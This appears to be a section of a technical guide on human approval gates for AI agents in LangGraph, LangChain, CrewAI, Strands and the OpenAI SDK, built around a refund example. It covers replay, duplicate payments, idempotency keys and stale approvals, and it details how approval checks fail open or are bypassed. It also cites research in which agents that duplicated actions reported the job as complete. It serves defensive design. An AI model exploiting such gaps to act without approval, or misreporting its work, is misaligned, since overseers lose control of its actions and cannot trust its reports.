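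A gate in its own node can show the supervisor everything in the state, but it protects only the path that leads through it. If another node also calls `issue_refund`, that call needs its own gate. Putting `interrupt()` inside the tool covers every call. LangChain demonstrates this with a `send_email` tool that also lets the reviewer change the recipient or the subject. But a tool can show only its own arguments, so `issue_refund` would have to look up the orders itself before the supervisor could compare them with the charge.

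### Fixed breakpoints

LangGraph can also pause before or after any node that the developer names in advance, for instance with `interrupt_before=["refund"]`. LangChain provides these breakpoints for stepping through a graph while debugging and advises against using them for human approval. A breakpoint stops at every refund, whatever the amount, and doesn't include a question for the reviewer or take an answer. To continue, the software calls the graph with `None` as the input.

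The support software makes the same call to restart a run after a crash. A script that restarts the support desk's unfinished runs could therefore continue a refund past a breakpoint before any supervisor had seen it. With `interrupt()`, the same script would be harmless, because LangGraph would start the `approve` node again and, with no answer to return, pause again.

### LangChain's approval middleware

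The refund graph has a fixed approval step, but an agent that chooses its own steps may call `issue_refund` on any turn. For such agents, LangChain supplies `HumanInTheLoopMiddleware`. Middleware is code that the framework runs around an agent's model calls and tool calls. This middleware compares each tool call with a list and uses `interrupt()` to pause the calls that need a person's approval.

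```python
def over_110(request):
    return request.tool_call["args"]["amount_cents"] > 11_000

decisions = ["approve", "edit", "reject"]

agent = create_agent(
    model="gpt-6.1-sol",
    tools=[find_charges, issue_refund, send_email],
    middleware=[HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(
        interrupt_on={
            "find_charges": False,
            "issue_refund": {"allowed_decisions": decisions,
                             "when": over_110},
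            "send_email": {"allowed_decisions": decisions},
        },
        interrupt_mode="per_call")],
    checkpointer=saver)
```

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes four decisions that a reviewer can make:

| Decision | What happens to the refund | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| `approve` | The tool runs as proposed | The tool's result |
| `edit` | The tool runs with the reviewer's arguments | A note about the change, then the result |
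| `reject` | The tool doesn't run | An error, with the reviewer's reason |
| `respond` | The tool doesn't run | The reviewer's message, as a successful result |

`reject` and `respond` are easy to confuse. Suppose the supervisor wants to stop the refund and types "These are two separate orders." If the software sends this as `reject`, the model receives an error that includes the reason. If the software sends it as `respond`, the model receives the same sentence as the result of a successful call to `issue_refund`, and may then tell the customer that her money is on its way. `respond` is meant for tools that only ask a person a question, such as an `ask_user` tool. Setting a tool to `True` in the list allows all four decisions, so the code above lists only the three that make sense for a refund.

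A rejection doesn't end the run. By default, the model receives a message saying that the tool did not run and that it should not try again unless the user asks. LangChain suggests writing a more specific message for tools with outside effects, such as "Don't refund either charge. Ask the customer which orders she placed." The model may still propose another refund, which would run without review if it were under €110.

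LangChain warns that a large edit to a tool call's arguments can lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool more than once. By default, the model therefore gets a note that the change was deliberate and that it shouldn't repeat its original call, although a developer can turn the note off. A supervisor can reasonably use `edit` to correct the amount of a refund, but if they disagree with the whole refund, it is better to reject it and explain why.

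### One request per turn or one per call

A model can propose several actions in one reply, such as refunds for a customer's two possible duplicates. In the default "batched" mode, the middleware lists both refunds in one request, and the software returns the decisions in the same order. If the supervisor's screen sorts the refunds by amount and the software returns the decisions in that order instead, the approval can be applied to the refund that the supervisor rejected.

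In "per-call" mode, each refund has its own approval request with its own ID, so the order of the answers doesn't matter. Tools that need no approval run straight away, whereas in batched mode they wait with the rest. LangGraph also checks each answer, and an edit can't switch to a different tool. LangChain recommends per-call mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in its next major version. The mode requires version 1.4.6 or later of the `langchain` package.

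In per-call mode, if the software sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others may run while their requests still appear to be open. Answering those requests again would run the tools twice, so for refunds the software should send one answer at a time. LangGraph also doesn't check edited arguments if the developer defined the tool's arguments with a JSON schema rather than a Pydantic model. If a supervisor then typed 480000 cents instead of 48000, the refund server would have to reject the amount.

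In per-call mode, the review happens as the tool call starts, so the supervisor may have to review a failed call again each time it is retried. To prevent this, the developer should list the approval middleware before any middleware that retries failed calls.

### Conditions on arguments

The `when` function determines whether a call needs human approval. `over_110` returns true for the €480 refund, so that call pauses, but returns false for a €50 refund.

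These conditions are hard to write well. One of LangChain's own examples pauses database queries unless they begin with `SELECT`, so a `SELECT` query that changes data runs without approval. For refunds, a limit on the amount is a much more reliable test, because the provider will send the amount specified in the call.

A condition also has to return the same result both times it runs, because the middleware checks it again when the agent resumes. If it returns false the second time, the tool runs and LangChain ignores the reviewer's decision, even a rejection. This can happen when the condition depends on the date or a running total. Suppose the condition requires approval once the day's automatic refunds have reached €500. At 11 p.m. the model proposes a €50 refund and the run pauses. The supervisor rejects it the next morning, but by then the daily total has reset to zero, so the condition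 returns false and the tool issues the refund. A safer design bases the condition only on the call's arguments and leaves the daily total to the refund server.

### Tools missing from the list

LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware* specifies that, by default, a tool with no entry in `interrupt_on` runs without approval. If a developer later adds an `issue_credit` tool and forgets to list it, the agent can issue credit without anyone approving it. A misspelled entry has the same effect, because an entry for `issue_refunds` doesn't cover `issue_refund`. Neither mistake causes an error, so a test that checks only whether refunds work won't reveal the missing approval step.

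A developer can reverse the default by building the list from the agent's tools:

```python
tools = [find_charges, issue_refund, send_email]
safe = {"find_charges"}
gate = {"allowed_decisions": ["approve", "edit", "reject"]}

interrupt_on = {t.name: False if t.name in safe else gate
                for t in tools}
```

Every tool now needs approval unless it is in `safe`. The rule covers the tools that exist when the program builds the list. If an MCP server adds a tool later, the developer has to rebuild the list before the agent can use it.

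### CrewAI's review of a finished task

The simplest way to pause for approval in CrewAI is to set `human_input=True` on a task. The agent then asks a person for input before it delivers its final answer, according to CrewAI's *Human input in agent execution*. The person reviews the task's output but doesn't see each tool call before it runs.

In the refund crew, the clerk's task is to call `issue_refund` and report the result. With `human_input=True` on that task, the supervisor reviews a message such as "Refund R-17 sent, €480". In CrewAI's enterprise product, according to *HITL Workflows* (HITL stands for "human in the loop"), negative feedback makes the crew retry the task with the feedback as added context, so an objection may lead the clerk to send a second refund.

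The setting is more useful on the investigator's task, because the supervisor can then read the findings, including any doubts about the brother's order, before the clerk starts. But the clerk still writes its own tool call, and no code compares that call with what the supervisor approved.

CrewAI's enterprise version can collect these reviews through a webhook, a web address that one program calls to notify another. CrewAI sends the task's output to the company's address and pauses the crew. The company's software later sends back the reviewer's comments and an `is_approve` value. It must include the webhook addresses again, because CrewAI doesn't carry them over from the start of the run. If the software omits them and the email task also needs review, the supervisor may never be notified. CrewAI adds all of the reviewer's comments to the context for later tasks, so a stray remark about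 another customer can influence the email.

### Human feedback in flows

Flows are a better place for an approval step, because the developer's code determines what runs after the review. CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows* describes a decorator, `@human_feedback`, that goes above a function in the flow. When the function finishes, CrewAI shows its output to a person and waits for a reply.

In the refund flow, a new function can describe the refund, while the existing `refund` function waits for approval:

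```python
    @listen("duplicate")
    @human_feedback(
        message="Send this refund?",
        emit=["approved", "rejected"],
        llm="gpt-6-luna",
        default_outcome="rejected")
    def propose(self):
        return describe_refund(self.state)

    @listen("approved")
    def refund(self, result):
        charge = later_charge(self.state.charges)
        self.state.refund_id = issue_refund(charge)
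```

The supervisor replies in ordinary words. The language model named in the `llm` setting then maps the reply to one of the outcomes listed under `emit`. If the outcome is "approved", `refund` runs. If it is "rejected", the flow ends because no function listens for that outcome.

Having a model turn the reviewer's written feedback into one of the listed outcomes is convenient for reviewing a draft, where "needs more detail" clearly means another revision. It is riskier for a payment. If the supervisor writes, "Fine, as long as it wasn't her brother's order," the model has to choose "approved" or "rejected", although the supervisor has done neither. CrewAI calls this routing "reliable and predictable" and notes that the model's structured output, where available, guarantees one of the listed outcomes, but the model can still choose the wrong one.

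For money, a developer can leave out `emit` and `llm` and have ordinary code read the reply:

```python
    @router(propose)
    def check_reply(self):
        reply = self.last_human_feedback.feedback
        if reply.strip().lower() == "approve":
            return "approved"
        return "rejected"
```

Now only the exact word "approve" releases the refund, and anything else counts as a refusal. The router is essential because, without `emit`, CrewAI passes the reply to the next function whatever it contains. A `refund` function listening directly to `propose` would then run even if the supervisor had typed "no".

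### Default outcomes and missing replies

If a reviewer presses Enter without typing anything, CrewAI uses the `default_outcome`. CrewAI recommends always setting one, and most of its examples use a safe value such as "needs_revision" or "rejected". In one example, which shows how a draft can loop back for revision, the default is "approved", so an empty reply publishes the draft. If a developer copied that example for refunds, a supervisor who pressed Enter to skip a request would issue the refund.

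The enterprise product has a similar setting that replies automatically to requests nobody answers by a deadline. For refunds, that reply should always be a rejection. The product can also send reviews by email, which people can answer without logging in. This is easy for a busy supervisor, but it makes approval only as secure as the supervisor's mailbox.

Another setting, `learn=True`, stores lessons from earlier feedback and has a model apply them to new output before the reviewer sees it. This can save work when the output is an article. With a refund, the model could change the description the supervisor reads, but `refund` would still take the charge from the flow's state, so the supervisor might approve something other than what the code sends. The setting is off by default and should stay off for payments.

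### Requests that wait overnight

By default, `@human_feedback` waits for someone to type a reply in the terminal, which ties up the program. A support desk would instead write a provider, a small class that sends the request elsewhere:

```python
class SupervisorInbox(HumanFeedbackProvider):
    def request_feedback(self, context, flow):
        post_to_inbox(context.flow_id, context.method_output)
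        raise HumanFeedbackPending(
            context=context,
            callback_info={"inbox": "refunds"})
```

Adding `provider=SupervisorInbox()` to the marker turns it on. As in LangGraph, an exception causes the pause. CrewAI saves the flow's state and returns a "pending" object to the program that started the flow. When the supervisor replies, the software loads the flow and continues it:

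```python
flow = RefundFlow.from_pending(flow_id)
flow.resume("approve")
```

By default, CrewAI saves a paused flow in a SQLite file, so a replacement server can resume the flow only if it can reach that file.

### Tool hooks

CrewAI has hooks for the tool calls that a crew's agents make themselves. A hook is a function that CrewAI runs before or after an event. A hook that runs before a tool call can inspect or change the call's arguments, or block the call, which makes it the closest CrewAI equivalent to LangChain's approval middleware.

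CrewAI's *Tool Call Hooks* describes two ways to block a tool call. A hook in the current style, marked with `@on`, raises a `HookAborted` exception with a reason. A hook in the older style, marked with `@before_tool_call`, returns `False`. In both cases the tool doesn't run, the agent receives a short message that a hook blocked the call, and the run continues.

CrewAI records the supervisor's reason for rejecting the refund only in its monitoring data. Without that reason, the agent may try the refund again or report the failure without an explanation. LangChain's `reject` is better because it passes the reason to the agent, which can then use a detail such as "two separate orders" to ask the customer a sensible question.

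In the refund flow, the developer's code calls `issue_refund` directly, not through an agent's tool call. A tool hook doesn't guard that call, so the flow needs the `@human_feedback` gate. A hook with a filter covers only the tools in that filter, and a tool that no hook covers runs without approval. To require approval by default, a developer can write one hook without a filter and list the few tools that are exempt.

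When there are several hooks, the approval hook should run last, because a later hook can change what the supervisor approved. CrewAI runs global hooks before a crew's own hooks, and each hook receives any changes the earlier ones made. If a global hook asks the supervisor to approve €480 and a crew's own hook then alters the amount, the tool runs with the altered amount.

### A hook that fails open

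The following gate sends the refund's details to an approval service and waits up to ten minutes for an answer. It looks correct:

```python
@on(InterceptionPoint.PRE_TOOL_CALL, tools=["issue_refund"])
def ask_supervisor(ctx):
    answer = approvals.ask(ctx.tool_input, timeout=600)
    if answer != "approve":
        raise HookAborted(reason="supervisor refused",
                          source="refund-gate")
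```

If the supervisor refuses, the hook blocks the refund. But if the approval service is down or the ten minutes run out, `approvals.ask` raises an ordinary error. According to CrewAI's *Execution Hooks*, CrewAI swallows every exception from a hook except `HookAborted` and continues the operation, so the refund goes out without approval.

CrewAI chose this so that one faulty hook can't crash a whole run. That is sensible for a hook that only keeps a log. For an approval gate it is the wrong way round, and the developer has to correct it in the hook:

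```python
@on(InterceptionPoint.PRE_TOOL_CALL, tools=["issue_refund"])
def ask_supervisor(ctx):
    try:
        answer = approvals.ask(ctx.tool_input, timeout=600)
    except Exception:
        raise HookAborted(reason="approval check failed",
                          source="refund-gate")
    if answer != "approve":
        raise HookAborted(reason="supervisor refused",
                          source="refund-gate")
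```

This version fails closed, because any error from the approval service becomes a `HookAborted` and the refund doesn't run. The broad `except Exception` that makes this version safe can disable an approval gate in LangGraph, so developers can't safely carry the pattern from one framework to the other.

The code in the `except` block is just as important. An earlier version of CrewAI's guide advised developers to "use try-except to prevent hook failures", but a developer who did so by logging the error and returning normally would still let the refund through. The current guide warns that exceptions other than `HookAborted` fail open, and advises raising `HookAborted` with a clear reason.

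CrewAI's own example of an approval gate, which covers sending emails, making purchases and deleting files, has no error handling. It asks for approval through `request_human_input`, which reads the answer from the terminal. Programs running on servers often have no terminal, and Python's usual function for reading typed input then raises an error. If `request_human_input` passes that error on, CrewAI will ignore it and carry out the action without approval.

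Hooks must also be synchronous functions. Calling a Python function written with `async def` doesn't run its code until something awaits it, so the approval prompt in an asynchronous hook might never appear.

A team can find most of these faults with a short test. The team replaces `issue_refund` with a harmless copy, shuts down the approval service and asks the crew for a refund. If the copy runs, the gate fails open. The team should repeat the test with an empty reply and with one that arrives after the time limit.

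### Other frameworks

Strands Agents, an open-source framework from Amazon Web Services, has the opposite default to LangChain's middleware. Once a developer adds its approval handler, every tool needs approval except those on a list of allowed tools. According to Strands Agents' *strands.vended_interventions.hitl.hitl*, the run stops if the developer's function for asking the reviewer fails. If the reviewer closes the window without answering and the function returns Python's empty value, `None`, the handler treats that as a refusal.

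Developers can weaken these defaults. The setting `["*", "!delete_files"]` lets every tool except `delete_files` run without approval, so a risky tool that the developer forgot to list can again run unchecked. Strands Agents also has an optional trust mode that lets a reviewer approve a tool for the rest of the session. A supervisor who trusts `issue_refund` after one correct refund has approved every later refund in that session, whatever the amount.

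In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the developer can mark a tool as needing approval either always or only when a function of its arguments returns true. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* illustrates this with a support agent whose emails need approval if the subject contains "refund", so a refund email with the subject "Your €480 is on its way" would go out without approval. The application can save a paused run as text and load it in another process.

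The example code in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* prints the name of each tool awaiting approval, then approves it on the next line without asking anyone. This shows the mechanics clearly, but a real service using the same code would approve every waiting tool call automatically. For cybersecurity work, the guide recommends blocking the action if a review times out or becomes unavailable, which is equally good advice for refunds.

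Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK handles unlisted tools more like Strands Agents does. In most configurations, a tool call that hasn't already been approved goes to a function the developer can use to ask the user. A hook that allows a call can't override a rule that denies it or requires asking a person.

For a refund agent, the Strands defaults are the safest starting point because they stop the refund even if the developer forgets a tool or the approval check breaks. LangGraph and CrewAI can be just as strict, but the developer has to write the list of safe tools and the error handling. The table covers tool calls and flow steps that a person can stop before they run, so it leaves out CrewAI's `human_input`.

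| Mechanism | What it gates | Tools nobody listed | Pause survives a restart | If the check breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph `interrupt()` | The code after the call | Run | Yes, with a database checkpointer | An error stops the run, unless the developer's code catches it |
| LangChain approval middleware | Tool calls on its list | Run | Yes, with a database checkpointer | An invalid per-call answer leaves the call waiting; a condition that turns false lets it run |
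| CrewAI `@human_feedback` | Flow steps that wait for an outcome | Run | Yes, with a provider that saves the pause | An empty reply takes the default outcome, which may be approval |
| CrewAI tool hook | Tool calls that match its filter | Run | No, because the hook waits inside the running program | The tool runs, unless the hook raises `HookAborted` |
| Strands Agents approval handler | All tool calls except allowed ones | Wait for approval | Yes, with a session manager that stores the state | An error while asking the reviewer stops the run |
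| OpenAI Agents SDK | Tools marked as needing approval | Run | Yes, if the application stores the run's state | An unanswered call stays paused; the application must handle timeouts |

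## What happens after approval: replay, duplicates and stale decisions

Suppose the supervisor approves the €480 refund the next morning. The software still has to send the money exactly once, and the facts behind the approval still have to be true when it does, but a working approval gate doesn't ensure either.

### A node that pays twice

When a LangGraph run resumes after a pause, LangChain explains, it goes back to the start of the node that called `interrupt()`, so all the code above the pause runs again. Here is a node that sends an approved refund and then asks about the email:

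```python
def refund_and_email(state):
    refund_id = issue_refund(state["duplicate"], 48_000)
    draft = write_email(state["customer"], refund_id)
    answer = interrupt({"question": "Send this email?",
                        "draft": draft})
    if answer is True:
        send_email(state["customer"], draft)
    return {"refund_id": refund_id}
```

If `issue_refund` doesn't look for an earlier refund of the same charge, the run goes like this:

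| Time | What happens | Refunds sent |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 16:00 | `issue_refund` sends €480 as refund R-17 | 1 |
| Monday, 16:01 | A model drafts the email, and the run pauses | 1 |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | The supervisor approves the email, and the node starts again | 1 |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | `issue_refund` sends another €480 as R-18 | 2 |
| Tuesday, 09:01 | The model writes a new draft, `interrupt()` returns the approval, and the new draft goes out | 2 |

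The customer receives €960 and an email that nobody has read. The state records only R-18. She would have received the payment twice even if the reviewer had rejected the email, because any answer restarts the node.

The repair is to give each effect its own node and leave only the question in the node that pauses:

```python
def refund(state):
    return {"refund_id": issue_refund(state["duplicate"], 48_000)}

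def draft_email(state):
    return {"draft": write_email(state["customer"],
                                 state["refund_id"])}

def approve_email(state) -> Command[Literal["email", "__end__"]]:
    answer = interrupt({"question": "Send this email?",
                        "draft": state["draft"]})
    return Command(goto="email" if answer is True else END)

def email(state):
    send_email(state["customer"], state["draft"])
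    return {"log": ["Emailed the customer"]}
```

Now only `approve_email` restarts. The refund's ID and the draft are already in a checkpoint, so the supervisor approves the text the customer will receive.

If a node has to contain several effects, LangChain recommends wrapping each one in a task, a function whose result LangGraph saves separately. When the node restarts, LangGraph reuses the saved results of finished tasks and reruns any task that started but didn't finish.

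Some developers would prefer a node that can detect whether it is resuming. Anthony asked for this on LangChain's forum, in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, after his team found duplicate log entries. The reply was that no supported method exists and that the intended design is to split the node. It also suggested recording in the state that the work is done. But a node's changes reach the state only when the node returns, so a marker set just before the pause in the same node would be lost.

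### Answers that reach the wrong question

A node can call `interrupt()` more than once. LangGraph then matches the saved answers to the questions by their order, not their content. This goes wrong if the node skips a question when it restarts:

```python
def approve(state):
    if fraud_warning(state["customer"]):
        interrupt("Dismiss the fraud warning?")
    send = interrupt("Send €480?")
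    ...
```

Suppose the supervisor answers yes to the first question. Overnight, another team clears the fraud warning, and the next morning the supervisor answers no to the second question, "Send €480?". When the node restarts, it skips the first question because the warning is gone, and applies the first saved answer, yes, to "Send €480?". Putting only one question in each node avoids this.

As described earlier, LangChain's approval middleware can let a rejected refund through if its approval condition turns false on resume, and it can run tools twice if a group is answered again after one invalid answer. According to LangChain, the middleware in batched mode also stops with an error if the condition changes for only some of the calls. In per-call mode, any middleware listed before the approval middleware runs again up to the pause. If that earlier middleware deducts each refund from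 the daily allowance, it will deduct the same refund twice.

### The gap between the payment and the checkpoint

Even the repaired `refund` node can pay twice. LangGraph saves no checkpoint in the middle of a node, so if the server stops just after the refund is sent, the node runs again.

Saving "refund sent" before making the request only reverses the error, because a crash between the two would leave a record of a refund the customer never got. The framework can't combine its database write and the provider's payment into one indivisible step, because it controls only the database. Even without a crash, a lost reply from the provider leaves the same uncertainty about whether the refund was made.

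*Agent libOS* (2026) notes that a mathematical proof of reliable recovery for Microsoft's Durable Functions, another durable-execution system, also excludes external calls, because repeated attempts can produce visible duplicates. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensures each tool call runs exactly once. It lists user reports of LangGraph tools running again on resume, and of CrewAI crews running twice and resending emails. These reports show that the faults occur in practice, but not how often.

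*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a tool carries out an action but its reply never reaches the agent. LangGraph agents completed 38.8% of the tasks correctly, about the same as the 39.2% for agents that called tools directly. When the software simply retried after an error, 53% of trials produced a duplicate effect. The models had only 3 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may recover better.

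### Idempotency keys

The usual remedy is for the software to send an idempotency key, a label for one intended action, with each request. When a second request arrives with the same key, an outside service that supports these keys returns the first result and doesn't act again.

```python
def refund(state):
    reply = payments.refund(
        charge=state["duplicate"],
        amount_cents=48_000,
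        idempotency_key=f"refund-{state['duplicate']}")
    return {"refund_id": reply.id}
```

The first request uses the key `refund-B`, and the provider sends €480. If the server crashes and the node reruns, it builds the same key and receives R-17 again. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the provider also compares the new request with the original, so a retry for €408 under the same key would produce an error. If the first request is still running, the software should wait and retry with the same key, because a new key could start a second refund.

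Code, rather than the model, should create the key. Zheng and colleagues had an agent transfer money with a unique reference, then restored it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. In all 10 trials, the agent wrote a new reference and the simulated bank paid twice. In 10 trials without the restore, the bank made no duplicate payments.

Code can get this wrong too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) builds the key from the agent's ID, the type of action, its contents and a time period. A retry would get a new key if it fell in the next period or if the model had reworded the reason for the refund. The charge ID is a safer key. If the company allows several partial refunds of one charge, it can use the ID of the approval request instead.

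In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how much keys help. Nine recent models worked through 25,930 episodes with simulated billing, email and other services, while the test software lost replies, delayed requests or delivered them twice. In a comparison using four of the models, offering keys for every action cut the share of episodes with duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents used the keys in 98% of cases. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1".

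### How long a key lasts

Services store idempotency keys for only a limited time. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* gives the storage period as at least 24 hours for version 1 of Stripe's API and 30 days for version 2. Chargebee, a billing service, recognises a repeated request for 30 minutes after the original.

A key therefore doesn't make the faulty node safe. Its two refund requests are 17 hours apart, which is within Stripe's limit but well outside Chargebee's. If the run paused on Friday and resumed on Monday, Stripe's shorter window could also have closed. The repaired graph finishes and saves the refund before the run pauses, so resuming doesn't send a second refund request, however long the wait. But a crash in the middle of the `refund` node on Friday night can still leave the refund unfinished until Monday.

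After the window closes, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one. Staff should look up the refund and contact Stripe if they can't find out what happened.

After a crash, the software also has to find out whether the action took place, in addition to preventing duplicates. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a system that combined keys, a log of intended actions and a check of the target service after each crash. It produced no duplicates in 200 crash and replay trials, while simpler versions produced 117. With the check turned off, the system still avoided duplicates, but it couldn't determine whether the action had gone through in any of the 100 trials where it crashed after acting.

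The full system ran at about a seventh of the speed of the least protected version. Xu used recorded model replies, so the comparison excludes the time models take to respond. The slowdown probably matters little for a refund agent, which spends much of its time waiting for a model or a person.

### When the service offers no key

Without keys, the natural approach is to check whether the action happened and retry only if it didn't. Li found that the strongest models do this well when the check can show whether it happened. After a lost reply, they caused duplicates in only 0.5% of episodes. But when the original request was still on its way, they caused duplicates in 56%, because the check found nothing and they sent a second request. When the network delivered one request twice, the duplicate rate was 74%.

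Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of a delayed request. Suppose an agent always completes the refund within time T when the original request is lost, which requires sending a second request. Let λ be the delay before a completed refund appears in the records. If the original request is only delayed and completes more than T + λ after the timeout, every check before the retry gives the same result as if the request had been lost. The agent therefore retries in both cases, and the customer gets two refunds when the original was only delayed. An agent that never retries avoids this, but leaves the customer without a refund when the request is lost.

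If the service guarantees a maximum request time, the software can wait that long, plus λ, and then check. In Li's tests, waiting two minutes produced exactly one action in 99% of episodes when the delay was always 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour did so in only 84% of episodes.

| Situation after a timeout | What the support software should do |
|---|---|
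| The provider accepts keys | Retry with the same key while it is valid |
| No keys, but a guaranteed maximum delay | Wait, look for the refund, then retry if it is missing |
| No keys and no guaranteed maximum | Look for the refund, then ask a person |
| The action is a standard receipt email | Decide in advance whether two emails or none would be worse |

The lookup is easier if each refund request includes the company's own reference. The developer should also check whether the client library retries failed requests automatically. In Li's tests, such retries reduced the share of episodes in which each action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because they sent duplicates before any error reached the model.

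Giving agents an unreliable way to check whether an action has already run can be worse than giving them none. Agents with no way to check usually asked the simulated operator, and duplicated 13% of actions that couldn't safely be repeated. The rate rose to 31% when they could check a record that updated late, because they relied on it. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent's final report described the job as complete, which wouldn't have alerted anyone to the problem.

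### Approvals that go out of date

A saved run stays intact while it waits, but the facts in it can go out of date, so a supervisor's decision that was right on Monday can be wrong on Tuesday. By then, a colleague may have refunded charge B by hand, the customer may have written that the charge paid for her brother's order, or the supervisor may have lost the authority to approve refunds.

LangChain advises reading prices, stock levels and policies again after a long pause, before acting. For the refund, the developer can add a node between `approve` and `refund`:

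```python
def recheck(state) -> Command[Literal["refund", "__end__"]]:
    approval = state["approval"]
    valid = (time.time() < approval["expires"]
             and fingerprint(state) == approval["fingerprint"]
             and may_approve(approval["supervisor"]))
    return Command(goto="refund" if valid else END)
```

`fingerprint` reads the current charge, orders and messages and computes a hash from them, the customer number and the refund amount. A hash is a short code that in practice changes if any of the data changes. The software stores the first hash with the approval request, so the comparison checks that the refund and the evidence still match what the supervisor was shown. If any test fails, the run ends and the ticket goes back for fresh lookups and a new decision.

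The comparison also catches changes made by other software. In CrewAI, for example, a later hook can alter the amount after the supervisor has approved it, so the comparison has to come after every step that can change the arguments.

The expiry time limits the damage from unrecorded events, such as a phone call. A shorter limit leaves less time for something to change, but supervisors have to approve some refunds again. For refunds, an hour after the decision seems more than enough, since the software normally acts within seconds.

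The recheck should be in its own node. If it were inside `refund` and the server crashed after the payment, the restarted node would find that charge B already had a refund and treat the approval as invalid. It would never reach the line that retrieves R-17 with the original key.

Rechecking in a separate node leaves a small gap, because the facts can change before the payment. When a withdrawn permission must take effect immediately, LangChain recommends checking it where the action takes effect, which here is the refund server. The approval service can sign the fingerprint with a key that the agent can't read, and the server can refuse any refund whose details don't match a valid signature. Even an agent that reached the server by another route would then need a supervisor's approval.

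### Signed mandates for agents that buy things

Payment standards are beginning to apply the same idea to agents that shop for a customer. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed documents, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay. Both contain a hash of the merchant-signed checkout, so a payment approved for one basket doesn't authorise another.

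Under AP2, if the customer is present, a trusted screen shows the final checkout and the customer signs it. If the customer is away, they sign limits in advance, and the agent signs the purchase it chooses. The merchant and the payment companies check that purchase against the limits, and AP2 requires them to use ordinary code, not a language model. It also recommends giving the advance approval the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. After submitting a purchase, the agent must not use the same approval for another unless it receives a rejection of the first.

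The second arrangement gives weaker evidence of what the customer wanted, because if the customer allows any flight under €300, a badly timed €290 flight passes every check. Refunds would also need different documents, because AP2 covers purchases.

The payment industry hasn't settled on a standard for agent payments. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, has released a draft framework and asked for comments. The framework would let companies involved in a card payment see what the customer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that how to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction remained unresolved.

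### Sagas

Some jobs fail after several actions have succeeded. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga for long database jobs. A saga splits the job into steps and gives each one a compensating action that offsets it. If step four fails, the software runs the compensating actions for steps three, two and one, in that order.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel, then finds that no car is available, so it has to cancel the hotel and then the flight. The cancellations may cost money, but the customer is no longer paying for a trip that can't take place.

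The refund job fits this pattern poorly because neither the refund nor the email has a reliable compensating action. Even when a compensating action exists, it may fail, or another program may already have acted on the result of the original step. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. The company also needs a tested way to recover.

Tools can make more actions reversible by preparing to undo them. In *CoAgent* (2026), each tool first saves whatever its undo step will need, such as a copy of a database it is about to delete. The system treats sending external emails and completing payments as unrecoverable, and holds such actions back until earlier agents' work is final.

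### Experiments on undoing an agent's work

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, applied sagas to language-model agents by recording each operation's inputs and outputs for use in its compensating action. Perera and colleagues used software, rather than the model, to handle recovery. Their software logs every tool call of an unmodified LangGraph agent. After a failure, it retries, looks for an alternative, and finally runs the compensating tools in reverse order.

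On customer-service tasks with injected failures, this raised success from 82% to 97% for airlines and from 90% to 100% for retail, compared with plain LangGraph. A run also counted as a success if the agent stopped without leaving unwanted effects. In a harder test, the third of three flight bookings always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. Plain LangGraph failed all three attempts, SagaLLM succeeded once and the new system succeeded twice. With the more advanced GPT-5.4, all three systems failed every time. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but they show that a stronger model doesn't make recovery dependable.

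Perera and colleagues' software also treats a tool with no compensating partner as having no side effects, so it would classify `send_email` as harmless. The safe default is to assume that such a tool has side effects.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds irreversible actions back until the rest of the job has succeeded. When an agent tries to send an email, for example, it receives a message that the email is queued, and the software sends it only when the whole group of actions is final. The researchers tested this on 500 failed jobs, in which the email should never have been sent.

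| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 100% |
| Saga compensation | 80% |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 40% |
| Holding the email until the job is final | 0% |
| Holding emails, but with the email tool labelled wrongly | 60% |

All the methods delivered the 500 valid emails in a matching test. Two older methods also sent no invalid emails, but needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on the developer classifying each tool correctly.

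The advantage was smaller on retail tasks in tau-bench, where the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail. Atomix finished 57% of the tasks cleanly, and restoring a checkpoint finished 53%. With 30 tasks per method, that difference could easily be due to chance. The other methods finished 7% or fewer.

Few agent systems support rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found that rollback was their rarest capability and that rollback of outside effects, such as payments, was even rarer.

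Holding actions back cannot fully protect a job that contains two irreversible ones. The software has to release the refund and the email one after the other, and the second may fail. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that no layer above the tools can prevent this unless the outside services can prepare an action and confirm it later. The support desk can still choose the order, and it should send the refund first because a missing email is easier to put right than an email promising money that never arrives.

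## Whether human reviewers catch bad actions

An approval gate stops a wrong refund only if the supervisor notices the mistake. In the largest experiment on this question, people approved most of the dangerous actions they saw.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

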